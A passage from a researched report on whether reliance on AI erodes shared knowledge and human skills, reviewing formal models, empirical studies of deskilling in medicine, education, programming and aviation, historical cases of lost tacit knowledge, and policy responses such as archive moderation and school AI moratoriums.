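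In the community with an elasticity of 5, the healthy state disappears at a collapse threshold of about 76.5 per cent accuracy. The healthy stock is still about a quarter of the ceiling just below this threshold, but the stock falls toward zero once accuracy passes it. The minimum viable stock rises as the AI improves, so a smaller loss of knowledge can cause collapse well before accuracy reaches the threshold. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that both patterns hold whenever the elasticity is above 4 and a healthy state exists.

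In the community with an elasticity of 2, knowledge declines gradually over the same range and decisions keep improving. But the community ends up worse off if AI makes people right about their own case 97 per cent of the time, because the stock then falls to about 0.04 and the chance of being right on both drops to 16 per cent. Even so, there is no threshold, and the stock returns to 0.90 if the AI is removed, so in the terms used for lakes, recovery involves a lag but no hysteresis.

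Sharing knowledge more widely protects either kind of community because each person's effort then reaches more people. In the first community, pooling the knowledge of twice as many people would raise the collapse threshold from about 76.5 to 79 per cent. Each further doubling brings a limited gain because the threshold grows only with the logarithm of the number of people who share knowledge.

### Whether less accurate AI would restore the stock

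If AI accuracy in the first community jumps from 73 to 78 per cent and stays there, the stock falls from 0.75 to half that level within about four periods, then declines more and more slowly. It takes about 70 periods to reach 0.03.

If accuracy then falls back to 75 per cent, the stock keeps shrinking, because the minimum at that accuracy is 0.043. If accuracy returns to 73 per cent, where the minimum is 0.016, the stock recovers, but it takes roughly 50 periods to rise above half its old level. A later response can therefore still work if it is stronger, as with a lake whose phosphorus has not yet passed the unstable point.

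Once the stock is below 0.002, even abandoning AI completely would not restore it, so the loss would be strictly irreversible. In this example, the stock takes more than 500 periods to fall that far, but Acemoglu and colleagues do not say how many years a period lasts. A community with a higher elasticity, or one that shared less knowledge to begin with, would have less time.

### An unmeasured elasticity and identical people

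Kallel and El Louadi call the elasticity the model's "unmeasured linchpin" and expect it to vary widely between fields. Doctors, lawyers and engineers have licences and reputations to protect and can be held liable for mistakes, so they may keep learning even when AI answers well. Acemoglu and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, where compulsory years of training guarantee a minimum of effort. Collapse might therefore be possible only in some fields.

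To measure the response, Kallel and El Louadi propose comparing how much people contribute publicly in teams, firms or regions that receive AI tools at different times. They would separately count people who contribute less and people who stop contributing, because they think the second group matters more for collapse. They acknowledge that people may respond differently over decades than over months.

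Such a study would not give a number comparable with 4. Kallel and El Louadi define elasticity as the response of effort to AI accuracy, whereas the condition concerns the response of effort to its reward. In the table, the rise from 68 to 76 per cent increases accuracy by about 12 per cent and lowers the reward by 31 per cent. The same people would therefore appear more than three times as elastic on Kallel and El Louadi's definition. The fall in posts on Stack Overflow cannot be compared with 4 either, because nobody knows how much ChatGPT reduced the reward for posting.

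The proof also treats everyone as identical. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model leaves out overlapping generations and differences in what people want, and argues that including them would change its conclusions about stability.

A calculation with the first community supports this objection. Suppose 1 per cent of people keep learning as hard as everyone did before AI, whatever the reward, while the rest still have an elasticity of 5. At an accuracy of 78 per cent, the stock now settles at about 0.37 instead of falling towards zero. If the AI is removed, the stock always returns to 0.90. In this example, a small group of committed learners removes the trap, provided the community can still share what they learn.

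Two of Kallel and El Louadi's other objections are harder to test. They argue that dividing knowledge into two fixed kinds leaves out new skills, such as judging an AI's answers, which might partly replace the old ones. They also point out that people once feared that writing would ruin the mind, as Socrates did in Plato's *Phaedrus*, and later feared the same of printing, which is a reason to doubt new predictions of decline. But they concede that AI can do the reasoning itself, whereas writing and printing stored and spread the results of reasoning.

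### Whether AI can supply general knowledge itself

Kallel and El Louadi think the most vulnerable assumption is that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Their main counterexample is AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are available to biologists everywhere.

Mathematics now provides a stronger example, because AI's contribution to general knowledge there is clearly above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45 per cent of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check.

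Acemoglu and colleagues had anticipated this possibility. In an extension, AI adds a fixed amount s to general knowledge in each period:

1/X_next = 1/(X + λE + s) + Σ²

They proved that the stock can then no longer vanish, because its lowest resting level is above zero. More accurate personal advice still reduces both human effort and the stock. They did not work out how many resting levels there are, so a community might still get stuck at a low one.

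In the example, AI's own contribution to general knowledge, s, has almost the same effect as the committed learners. If AI supplied an amount equal to 1 per cent of what people produced before it arrived, the trap would disappear. In the basic model, general knowledge therefore collapses completely only if AI's contribution is zero or very small.

How far this helps depends on the field. Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to produce new knowledge where a computer can check the result, as in games and formal proofs. Where checking is slow or expensive, they expect its output to become self-referential. A model can prove a theorem without new observations of the world, but finding out whether a new drug has side effects or how a court is applying a new law requires them. The 722 manuscripts are therefore strong evidence about mathematics but only weak evidence about medicine or law.

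Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, tested what happens when facts change and a model learns mostly from earlier models. The facts were the home cities of 2,000 fictional people. Le trained a small language model over ten generations. In each generation, 30 per cent of the training text stated the current facts and the rest came from the previous model. When 40 per cent of the people moved between generations, the model gave the right city for 12 per cent of them and an outdated one for 8 per cent. A model trained only on current text got 53 per cent right. The test shows why copying cannot replace fresh observation, but today's models are far larger and can look things up.

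AI can also help people share what they learn. Kallel and El Louadi give the example of a doctor who uses it to turn a difficult case into a published report. In the equations, this would raise λ, so less effort could maintain the same stock.

Acemoglu and colleagues examined a similar effect by assuming that more accurate AI also enlarges the community that shares knowledge. They found that knowledge still dwindles towards zero as accuracy increases without limit, unless the community grows fast enough to offset the lost effort. One unit of precision here is the amount that makes someone right about their own case 68 per cent of the time. With a cost exponent of 1.2, knowledge dwindles if each further unit of AI precision multiplies the effective size of the community by less than about 12. With an exponent of 1.5, the threshold is about 2.7. Nobody has measured how fast AI improves sharing.

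### If AI gets worse when people stop learning

The basic version of Acemoglu and colleagues' model takes AI's accuracy as given, so AI stays accurate even after general knowledge has vanished. Kallel and El Louadi add a link from general knowledge to AI's reliability, and present the eventual decline of AI advice as the model's most distinctive prediction, but the basic version does not predict this decline.

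The link could make collapse less likely. Le analyses a model in which people can either find something out themselves or ask an AI that learned from what people wrote. Finding out always gives the right answer but costs a share c of its value. Asking is free and gives the right answer with probability a. If the AI is more reliable than 1 − c, more people ask, less first-hand knowledge reaches the next AI, and its accuracy falls. If it is less reliable, more people go back to finding out. The system settles where

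a = 1 − c

If finding out costs 30 per cent of an answer's value, the AI ends up right 70 per cent of the time. When copying is perfect and a share u of facts changes with each new model, the share of training text that must come from people who found out for themselves is

f = u(1 − c) / [c(1 − u)]

When 5 per cent of facts change, that share is about 12 per cent. Knowledge does not collapse, but people are no better off than they were without AI, because its accuracy has fallen until asking it is worth no more than finding things out themselves.

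Easier checking would change this. If checking an AI answer used up 5 per cent of its value, and people worked out the answer themselves only when the AI was wrong, their average payoff would rise from 70 to about 93 per cent of the value of a free correct answer. Le proved these results within the model and confirmed them in simulations, but has not tested them with real users.

The two models reach different conclusions partly because they make different assumptions about learning. In Le's model, finding something out takes the same effort no matter how little everyone else knows, so people can always go back to learning for themselves. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, learning becomes less rewarding as general knowledge disappears. Le's assumption fits simple facts, such as a shop's opening hours. The assumption of Acemoglu and colleagues is a better fit for a subject like pathology,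 which nobody could rebuild alone from a single patient.

### Simulations of people, AI and a shared archive

Nettasinghe and Zhao (2026), in *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web*, simulate a larger system. Their model follows the size and quality of a shared archive such as Wikipedia, the skill of people, the skill of AI, and the number of questions people ask the AI. The size of the archive, K, changes according to

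dK/dt = hH + wQp − δK

H is human skill, Q is the number of questions people ask the AI, and p is the share of AI material that moderators let in. The constants h and w set how much people and AI contribute, and δ is the rate at which old material drops out. Four more equations describe how the other quantities affect one another. For example, AI trained on a poor archive becomes less skilled, and less skilled people ask it more questions.

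Nettasinghe and Zhao ran the model with nine sets of constants. In the run they call healthy growth, h is ten times w and people learn more from the archive than from AI. Human skill and the archive both grow more than they would without AI, though the archive's quality is slightly lower. In the worst run, w is ten times h and people learn more from AI. Human skill, AI skill and the quality of the archive all decline, and the number of questions rises sharply. In another run, AI learns much faster from its users' feedback, and its skill keeps rising even as the archive gets worse.

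They conclude that stricter moderation can prevent the collapse, but in the run behind this claim, h was also five times as large as in the worst run and w was 40 per cent lower. The improvement may therefore come partly from people contributing more and AI less.

All nine runs start from the same conditions, and none reverses a change after the damage is done. The runs show only that different constants lead to different results, although Nettasinghe and Zhao describe some of the boundaries between outcomes as tipping points. To test for hysteresis, they would have to start from the collapsed state, restore the constants of the healthy run and see whether the system recovered.

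Nettasinghe and Zhao also fitted the archive equation to English Wikipedia for the 33 months before ChatGPT's release and the 33 months after. The human constant h fell from 0.70 to 0.22, and the AI constant w rose from almost zero to 0.96, which they interpret as a shift from human to AI contributions. However, they had no data on which pages AI had written or how often people had used it, so they used Wikipedia's page views as a proxy for questions to AI. In the fitted equation, each active editor accounts for fewer new pages than before and page views account for more, which could happen for reasons unrelated to AI. Nettasinghe and Zhao call the fit a proof of concept, not a causal test.

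Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, make a stronger claim with a simpler model. It follows human ability H, the quality of data Q and the capability of AI models M. With some constants combined, the equations are

dH/dt = a(1 − u) − buH + r₁

dQ/dt = cH − duM + r₂

dM/dt = eQ − fuM + r₃

Here u is the share of thinking that people hand over to AI, and the last term in each line stands for outside help such as education or better data. Wu and colleagues state that when u passes a critical value, the good state becomes unstable and the system moves to a worse one.

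They do not derive that critical value, and these equations don't have one. With u held constant, every term is either fixed or proportional to H, Q or M, so there is only one resting point, and it is stable whenever u is above zero. Human ability at that point is [a(1 − u) + r₁]/(bu), which declines smoothly as u rises and returns to its old level when u falls back.

Wu and colleagues mark the threshold in their simulation at the point where data quality falls most steeply. This fall resembles the steep but reversible rise in phosphorus in the lake with b = 0.70. A true threshold would require a further mechanism, such as people handing over more of their thinking as their own ability declined. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) derives a true threshold for human capability, a minimum level below which capability keeps falling.

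## Whether skills lost to AI come back

People who lose a skill because they rely on AI can probably relearn it, usually faster than they learned it the first time. Recovery is harder when beginners use AI from the start and never acquire the skill, or when a workplace loses everyone who could teach it.

Many experiments have measured how well people perform just after losing access to AI, but very few have followed them long enough to see whether the skill returns.

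### Skills that people already had

Some of the best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for polyps, small growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark likely polyps on the screen.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The doctors found an adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of the 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of the 648 after.

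*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this an early signal. Nobody assigned doctors to AI at random, so seasonal changes or a different mix of patients might explain the fall. The estimate is also imprecise, ranging from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. An outside expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) also warned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

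The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, so the study could not show whether their skill would return once they stopped. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing that. In this Norwegian trial, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows the share in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

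| Doctors | Before AI (%) | With AI (%) | After AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| 6 experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once it was taken away, neither group performed significantly better or worse than at the start. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss seen in Poland may disappear once doctors stop using AI.

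That is plausible, but the trial did not measure unaided skill during the AI phase, so there may have been no loss to recover from. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, and may have hardly relied on it. Their results are also compatible with a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Among the inexperienced doctors, more than a year of ordinary improvement may have hidden a loss, and three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

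In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) also took AI away from people who had been using it. Over four months, 54 people wrote essays in three sessions, each using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools, while electrodes recorded their brain activity. In a fourth session, 18 of them switched from ChatGPT to no tools or the reverse. The former ChatGPT users showed weaker coupling between brain regions in two frequency bands, which the researchers interpreted as under-engagement.

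In a comment on that study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that it needed about 159 participants. They also point out that the paper reports one result of the fourth session in two opposite ways. Participants in that session wrote about topics they had already covered, and there was no comparison group that did so with its old tool, so familiarity with the topic might explain some of the differences. Weaker coupling might reflect lower motivation or a change of strategy. Even if the effect is real, a single unaided session cannot show how long it lasts.

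Performance can also drop after AI use without any loss of skill. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In the second, some participants worked on fractions with an AI assistant, and then everyone attempted three more problems without it. Those who had used AI solved 71 per cent of those problems, compared with 77 per cent for those who had worked alone.

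The session took about 15 minutes, too short for anyone to forget how fractions work. But the group working alone had just practised on 11 problems, while many people in the AI group had merely copied answers. Some people in the AI group may also have become less willing to try. In the first experiment, they skipped 20 per cent of the final problems, compared with 11 per cent for the group working alone, but the researchers had accidentally removed more weak participants from the group working alone. After they corrected this in the second experiment, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant.

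People who mainly asked the assistant for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent. Participants chose their own approach, so differences between the people, rather than how they used the assistant, may explain part of the gap.

### Skills that beginners do not acquire

The evidence of harm is stronger for people who are still learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested two AI tutors on nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. One tutor behaved like ordinary ChatGPT, and the other had instructions designed to protect learning. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the students practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, and a comparison group used only textbooks and notes.

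Grades on the practice problems were 48 per cent higher with the ordinary chatbot than without AI, and 127 per cent higher with the protective tutor. When the researchers took AI away, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than students who had never had AI. The protective tutor largely avoided this harm. This was a randomised trial, so it is good evidence that an AI tutor's design affects learning. The trial covers one school and a few topics, and does not show whether the students later caught up.

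In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar loss among programmers learning something new. They gave 52 people two tasks that required Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, about 15 per cent of the available marks, and was not significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted AI users into six groups.

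| How people used AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39 |
| Asked a few questions, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35 |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65 |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68 |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86 |

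These groups are far too small to rank the methods, and more curious people may have asked better questions. Still, the people who had AI write all the code saved only a few minutes and learned much less than those who asked it to explain.

Longer records suggest that such losses accumulate. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 Chinese students in grades 7 to 12 for 30 months and used differences in when they started using AI to estimate its effects. After students adopted AI, they finished their homework 30 per cent faster and scored 18 per cent higher on it, but their monthly exam scores fell by 20 per cent within six months. Their scores fell by 18 per cent on the high-school entrance exam and 24 per cent on the college entrance exam, and the full effect took about two years to appear.

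This design controls for fixed differences between students, such as general ability. It would still exaggerate the harm if students turned to AI because they had begun to fall behind. A study by Rismanchian and colleagues reduces that bias by comparing different kinds of mathematics problem on an online tutor. The data set covers 3.2 million interactions over ten years, according to *PAUSE* (2026). After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on practice problems they could easily paste into a chatbot than on problems with graphs. They also did worse on the easily pasted problems in supervised tests.

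AI can also help people learn. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment with 274 people, in which those who got ChatGPT's hints in mathematics improved by 17 per cent and those who got no help improved by 1.85 per cent. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people who received feedback on how they were using AI later performed about as well without AI as people who had never used it.

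In a November 2026 review for Stanford's AI Hub for Education, Walker, Fesler and colleagues identified 52 studies, from a collection of 1,686 papers, that were strong enough to test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when they used AI to understand material than when they had it produce their work, but neither use helped consistently. Some gains were still present three days to a week later. The review found no evidence on whether gains last longer.

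Many of these studies end after comparing people who used AI with people who did not, so they can show that someone learned less but not how much extra practice would close the gap. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which examines medical training, argues that the fading of a learned skill is the easiest loss to repair in principle, because the learner can resume the practice that AI displaced. Someone who never learned the skill must go through the original training, perhaps while working full-time.

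### A model in which lost ability stays lost

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, uses a model to show how a temporary period of heavy AI use could permanently reduce adaptive capacity, the ability of a worker, firm or research team to deal with unfamiliar problems. People maintain this capacity through exploration, which includes diagnosing faults, testing alternatives and revising failed attempts.

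Let z be adaptive capacity, s the amount of exploration and a the intensity of AI use, each between 0 and 1. Then

s = s₀ − αa

dz/dt = ηs z^γ (1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z

In the first equation, s₀ is the amount of exploration without AI, and α is how much of it AI replaces. If an AI system made people explore more, α would be negative and capacity would grow with AI use.

In the second equation, the first term is the capacity that exploration rebuilds, and the second is the capacity lost as work becomes routine. The constants η and ρ set the speed of each. The exponent γ describes how much existing capacity helps people build more. If γ is 2 and capacity is low, halving capacity cuts rebuilding to about a quarter but losses only to a half. A weak community therefore has more trouble replacing the capacity it loses, just as a murky lake has trouble clearing when it recycles phosphorus faster than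 it loses it.

Battu's benchmark sets η = 4, ρ = 1, γ = 2, s₀ = 0.85 and α = 0.6. These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates. Apart from zero, capacity is then at rest when

z(1 − z) = (1 − s)/(4s)

The left side has a maximum of 0.25, at z = 0.5. The right side is 0.25 when s = 0.5, so the healthy state disappears if exploration falls below 0.5. Exploration falls to 0.5 at an AI intensity of (0.85 − 0.5)/0.6, or about 0.58. Without AI, the right side is about 0.044, and the equation has two solutions, a healthy level of 0.954 and a minimum viable level of 0.046.

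| AI intensity | Healthy capacity | Minimum viable capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.046 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | none | none |

In the model, if AI use passes the collapse threshold and later returns to zero, capacity recovers unless it has already fallen below 0.046, less than a twentieth of its maximum. Capacity takes about 5.1 time units to fall from its healthy level to 0.046 with AI at full intensity, and about 32 at an intensity of 0.6, just above the threshold. One time unit is how long capacity would take to fall to about 37 per cent of its starting level if people stopped exploring.

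If people cut their use from full intensity to 0.4 instead of to zero, they have only about 2.9 time units to do so, because capacity must still be above 0.20.

The loss may be hard to notice in the meantime. People with little adaptive capacity can still do familiar work well, but they struggle to leave a routine that no longer suits their circumstances. In Battu's model, the rate at which they leave is roughly proportional to e^(−c/z), where z is adaptive capacity and c is larger when switching is harder. If c is 2, a fall in capacity from 0.95 to 0.5 makes switching nearly seven times slower.

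The trap depends on the assumption that γ is greater than 1. The next table changes only that exponent.

| Exponent (γ) | AI intensity at which the healthy state disappears | Capacity needed to recover once AI use is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.046 |
| 1.5 | 0.76 | 0.002 |
| 1.2 | 0.92 | less than a millionth |
| 1 or less | never | any amount |

With an exponent of 1.5, people would have to lose 99.8 per cent of maximum capacity before the damage became permanent. With an exponent of 1 or less, the healthy state survives even at full AI intensity, and capacity always returns after AI use ends. Battu acknowledges that recovery is smooth when the exponent is below 1. He justifies the higher value by noting that rebuilding a weak ability often requires mentors, established routines and some earlier competence.

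The model also leaves out help from outside, such as teachers elsewhere adding a small, steady amount of capacity. In the benchmark, help equal to a little over 1 per cent of what a healthy community rebuilds by itself would remove the trap once AI use ended.

### Relearning, and pilots who rarely fly by hand

Research on individual memory suggests an exponent well below 2. In 1885 Hermann Ebbinghaus reported memorising lists of meaningless syllables, waiting, then learning them again. Relearning took about a third less time than first learning after one day, and about a fifth less after 31 days, even when he could recall little beforehand. Murre and Dros (2015) repeated the experiment with one person and found a similar pattern. Performance can therefore fall much further than the underlying memory does.

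First learning does not fit an exponent of 2 very well either. In *Mechanisms of Skill Acquisition and the Law of Practice*, Newell and Rosenbloom (1981) collected practice records for many tasks and found that improvement was fastest at the beginning. With an exponent above 1, learners would start slowly and speed up, and somebody with no ability could never begin. But people begin new skills all the time, because others teach them.

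Skills can fade a lot even when they are easy to relearn. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) combined results from 53 papers in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*. After more than a year without practice, performance had fallen by an average of 1.4 standard deviations, a very large drop. Skill at mental tasks faded more than skill at physical ones. This is a reason for concern about AI, which mostly replaces mental work.

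Airline pilots show the same difference. Autopilots have flown most of each flight for decades, so many pilots get little manual practice. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand mostly well, even those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising when an instrument had failed.

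Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues (2010), in *The relationship between manual handling performance and recent flying experience in air transport pilots*, tested 66 pilots and found that recent hand flying predicted their performance better than total experience did. This suggests that manual skill follows current practice fairly closely, so it should improve when practice resumes. But the researchers did not vary how much the pilots practised, and pilots who enjoy flying by hand may be better at it anyway.

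The evidence from memory and flying therefore suggests that most individual skills come back after a lag. But it comes mainly from people who had learned something thoroughly and were willing to practise again. AI may weaken that willingness, as the skipped fraction problems suggest. Battu also describes a possible feedback in which less able people are more tempted to ask for answers, and so practise even less. This could keep skill low while AI remains available, even if relearning is easy. If people gave up AI completely, this feedback would stop.

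### When nobody is left to teach

Battu's assumption is more convincing for a profession or an organisation than for an individual. A surgeon with rusty skills can still practise under a colleague, but a hospital without experienced surgeons cannot train new ones by itself. In many occupations, beginners learn by doing the simpler parts of an expert's work. If AI takes over those parts, the work still gets done, but beginners lose that way of becoming experts.

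*Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports interviews with junior software developers about how AI has changed their learning. In 12 of 13 accounts, juniors no longer asked senior colleagues which library to use or how to write a piece of code. They still asked about business rules, project conventions and overall software design. Seniors may spend their time on more valuable questions, but they also see less of how juniors think. Most participants believed they were learning less deeply than people who had learned by reading and trial and error. These are perceptions from a small group, and the researchers did not test anyone's skill.

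Robotic surgery shows how a technology other than AI can deprive trainees of practice. *Shadow Learning* (Beane, 2019) compared traditional and robotic operations in American teaching hospitals. In a traditional operation, the senior surgeon needs help, so a trainee takes part throughout. A surgeon using a robot can do nearly everything alone, and trainees in the study often just watched. A minority still became competent by specialising early, practising on simulators and operating with little supervision.

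Beginners also cannot learn on the job if nobody hires them. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used American payroll records to study occupations where AI can do much of the work. They reported a 13 per cent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25, while employment of older workers in the same occupations was stable or growing. They tried to rule out other causes, such as shocks to particular firms, but could not randomise who used AI. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found that AI had almost no effect on earnings or hours in Denmark, so the loss of junior jobs may not be happening everywhere.

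The effects of a hiring freeze take a long time to appear. Suppose a profession recruits 100 people a year at age 25. Recruits can train others from age 35 until they retire at 65, so 3,000 people can teach at any time. If recruitment stops for ten years and then resumes, there are still 3,000 teachers for the first ten years, because people already in training keep qualifying. The number then falls to 2,000 by year 20, stays there until year 40, and returns to 3,000 only in year 50.

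The profession could shorten this lag by recruiting 200 people a year for the ten years after the freeze, which would bring it back to 3,000 teachers by year 30. But if recruitment stopped for 40 years, the last teacher would retire, and resuming recruitment would no longer be enough to restore the profession.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) examined how such a loss might happen. Tacit knowledge is what people know how to do but cannot fully write down. After interviewing American weapons designers, they concluded that designing a bomb required not only formulas and computer programs but also judgement, which designers developed over years of working with experienced colleagues and comparing predictions with test explosions. If a whole generation stopped designing weapons, the ability might disappear even if the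 documents survived.

They supported this with the history of the Soviet and British bombs. A spy had given the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design, and British scientists had worked on the American project. Yet the Soviet programme took about four years and the British one about five, compared with roughly three for the American one. Both countries also had to produce plutonium, which accounts for much of that time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tacit knowledge.

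A test at the Livermore weapons laboratory in the 1960s, however, suggests that lost skills may be recoverable. The laboratory asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design in about three years. They did not have to build the bomb, though, and much of the tacit knowledge is in the building. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore do not claim that the loss would be permanent, but they expect that people would need considerable effort to reinvent the skill.

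The United States later had to do this with Fogbank, a classified material used in some of its nuclear warheads. A plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, stopped making Fogbank in 1989. About a decade later, the government needed more to refurbish old warheads but could not produce any. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the experts had retired or left.

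Engineers built a new facility and tried to reconstruct the process, but the first batches did not work properly. They discovered that the original raw material had contained an impurity that the finished product needed, and that modern cleaning removed it. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so even complete records of what they knew might not have been enough. The agency spent tens of millions of dollars on the problem and succeeded in 2008.

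Reopening the plant had not brought the skill back, so this was more than a lag. The agency had to pay for new research before it could resume production, much as a group below Battu's minimum viable capacity would need outside help. It could hire trained chemists from elsewhere and compare new batches with the old material. If an occupation lost its experts everywhere at once, fewer people would be available to help.

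## What reversal would require, and who would carry it out

Using less AI would reverse some of the damage to public information and skills. Where a loss sustains itself, people would also have to remove what has accumulated, weaken the feedback loop that maintains the loss, or rebuild from the knowledge that survives. Lake managers have tried all of these approaches. Each has a counterpart for information and skills, but researchers have measured the effects of only a few of these counterparts.

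### Limiting the accuracy of AI advice

The town of Ely reduced the pressure on Shagawa Lake by treating its wastewater. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, the equivalent is a limit on how accurate AI's personal advice may be, so that people still have a reason to learn. A regulator would add random errors to the advice. If the AI's own precision is τ and the errors have precision κ, people receive advice with a precision of

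1 / (1/τ + 1/κ)

Setting κ to zero makes the advice useless, and a very high κ leaves it almost unchanged.

Acemoglu and colleagues proved that in communities where knowledge can collapse, the best long-run level of precision is always below the collapse threshold. As people share knowledge more widely, the best level approaches 1/α times the threshold, where α is the exponent in the cost of effort. If α is 1.2, that limit is about 83 per cent of the threshold.

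The limit might have to be very strict. In the earlier example with an effort elasticity of 5, general knowledge collapses if AI makes people right about their own case more than about 76.5 per cent of the time. The long-run chance of being right about both the general question and one's own case is highest when AI raises accuracy on one's own case to about 70 per cent. People reach 68 per cent without AI, so their chance of being right about both rises by only about 0.3 percentage points.

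With an elasticity of 2, the best accuracy is about 81 per cent, and the gain is about 4 points. A regulator who chose 81 per cent for a community whose elasticity was 5 would cause the collapse that the limit was meant to prevent. Nobody knows where to set the limit, because the elasticity hasn't been measured.

If general knowledge has already fallen too far, Acemoglu and colleagues recommend blocking AI advice until knowledge recovers, then permanently allowing advice up to the best level of accuracy. If knowledge in the community with an elasticity of 5 had dropped from 0.75 to 0.03, blocking the advice would bring it back to half its old level in about 12 periods, compared with roughly 50 if the advice's accuracy were only reduced to 73 per cent. Blocking works only if knowledge is still above its minimum viable stock.

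This recommendation leaves out losses during the suspension because Acemoglu and colleagues judge policies by average welfare over an unlimited future, and losses in any finite period don't change that average. But the people living through the suspension would lose useful advice, and deliberate errors in medical advice could injure patients. People could also avoid the limit by running a freely available model on their own computers.

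### Deciding what an archive admits

The city of Eagan filtered stormwater before it reached LeMay Lake. An archive such as Wikipedia can similarly reject poor material before it enters. Nettasinghe and Zhao represent this with a formula:

share admitted = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(a − a₀)))

Here a is the accuracy of AI material, a₀ is the accuracy at which moderators admit half of it, and k measures how sharply they separate good material from bad. Nettasinghe and Zhao chose a₀ = 0.9 and k = 20 to represent medical research, and a₀ = 0.6 and k = 8 for open-source software. If AI material is 80 per cent accurate, moderators admit about 12 per cent of it to the medical archive and about 83 per cent to the software archive.

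One simulation raised a₀ from 0.5 to 0.8 and changed nothing else. The archive's quality and the AI's skill improved, but the archive ended up smaller. This is a cleaner test of moderation than the run that also changed how much people and AI contributed. But the simulated archive was already healthy, so the test doesn't show whether moderation can repair a damaged one.

The formula also leaves out the work of checking. In February 2023 the science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld stopped accepting stories for several weeks because about 500 machine-written submissions had arrived that month, alongside about 700 legitimate ones. In August 2025 Wikipedia reduced this work by letting administrators delete a page without the usual week of discussion if it shows clear signs of unchecked AI writing, such as references that do not exist. The rule mainly catches careless users. Stricter rules can drive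 away newcomers Wikipedia needs, as its earlier ones did.

### School restrictions in New York City and Los Angeles

The two largest school districts in the United States both restricted students' use of generative AI on 2 September 2026. New York City's one-year moratorium covers two-thirds of its students, according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2026). Los Angeles blocked generative AI on district devices for a year, according to *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026).

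| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Students covered | nearly 600,000, up to grade 8 | about 378,000, all grades |
| High schools | most classes restricted, pilots for up to 50,000 students | fully covered |
| New screen-time limits in the same year | yes | yes |
| Recommendations due | April 2027 | end of the 2026–27 school year |

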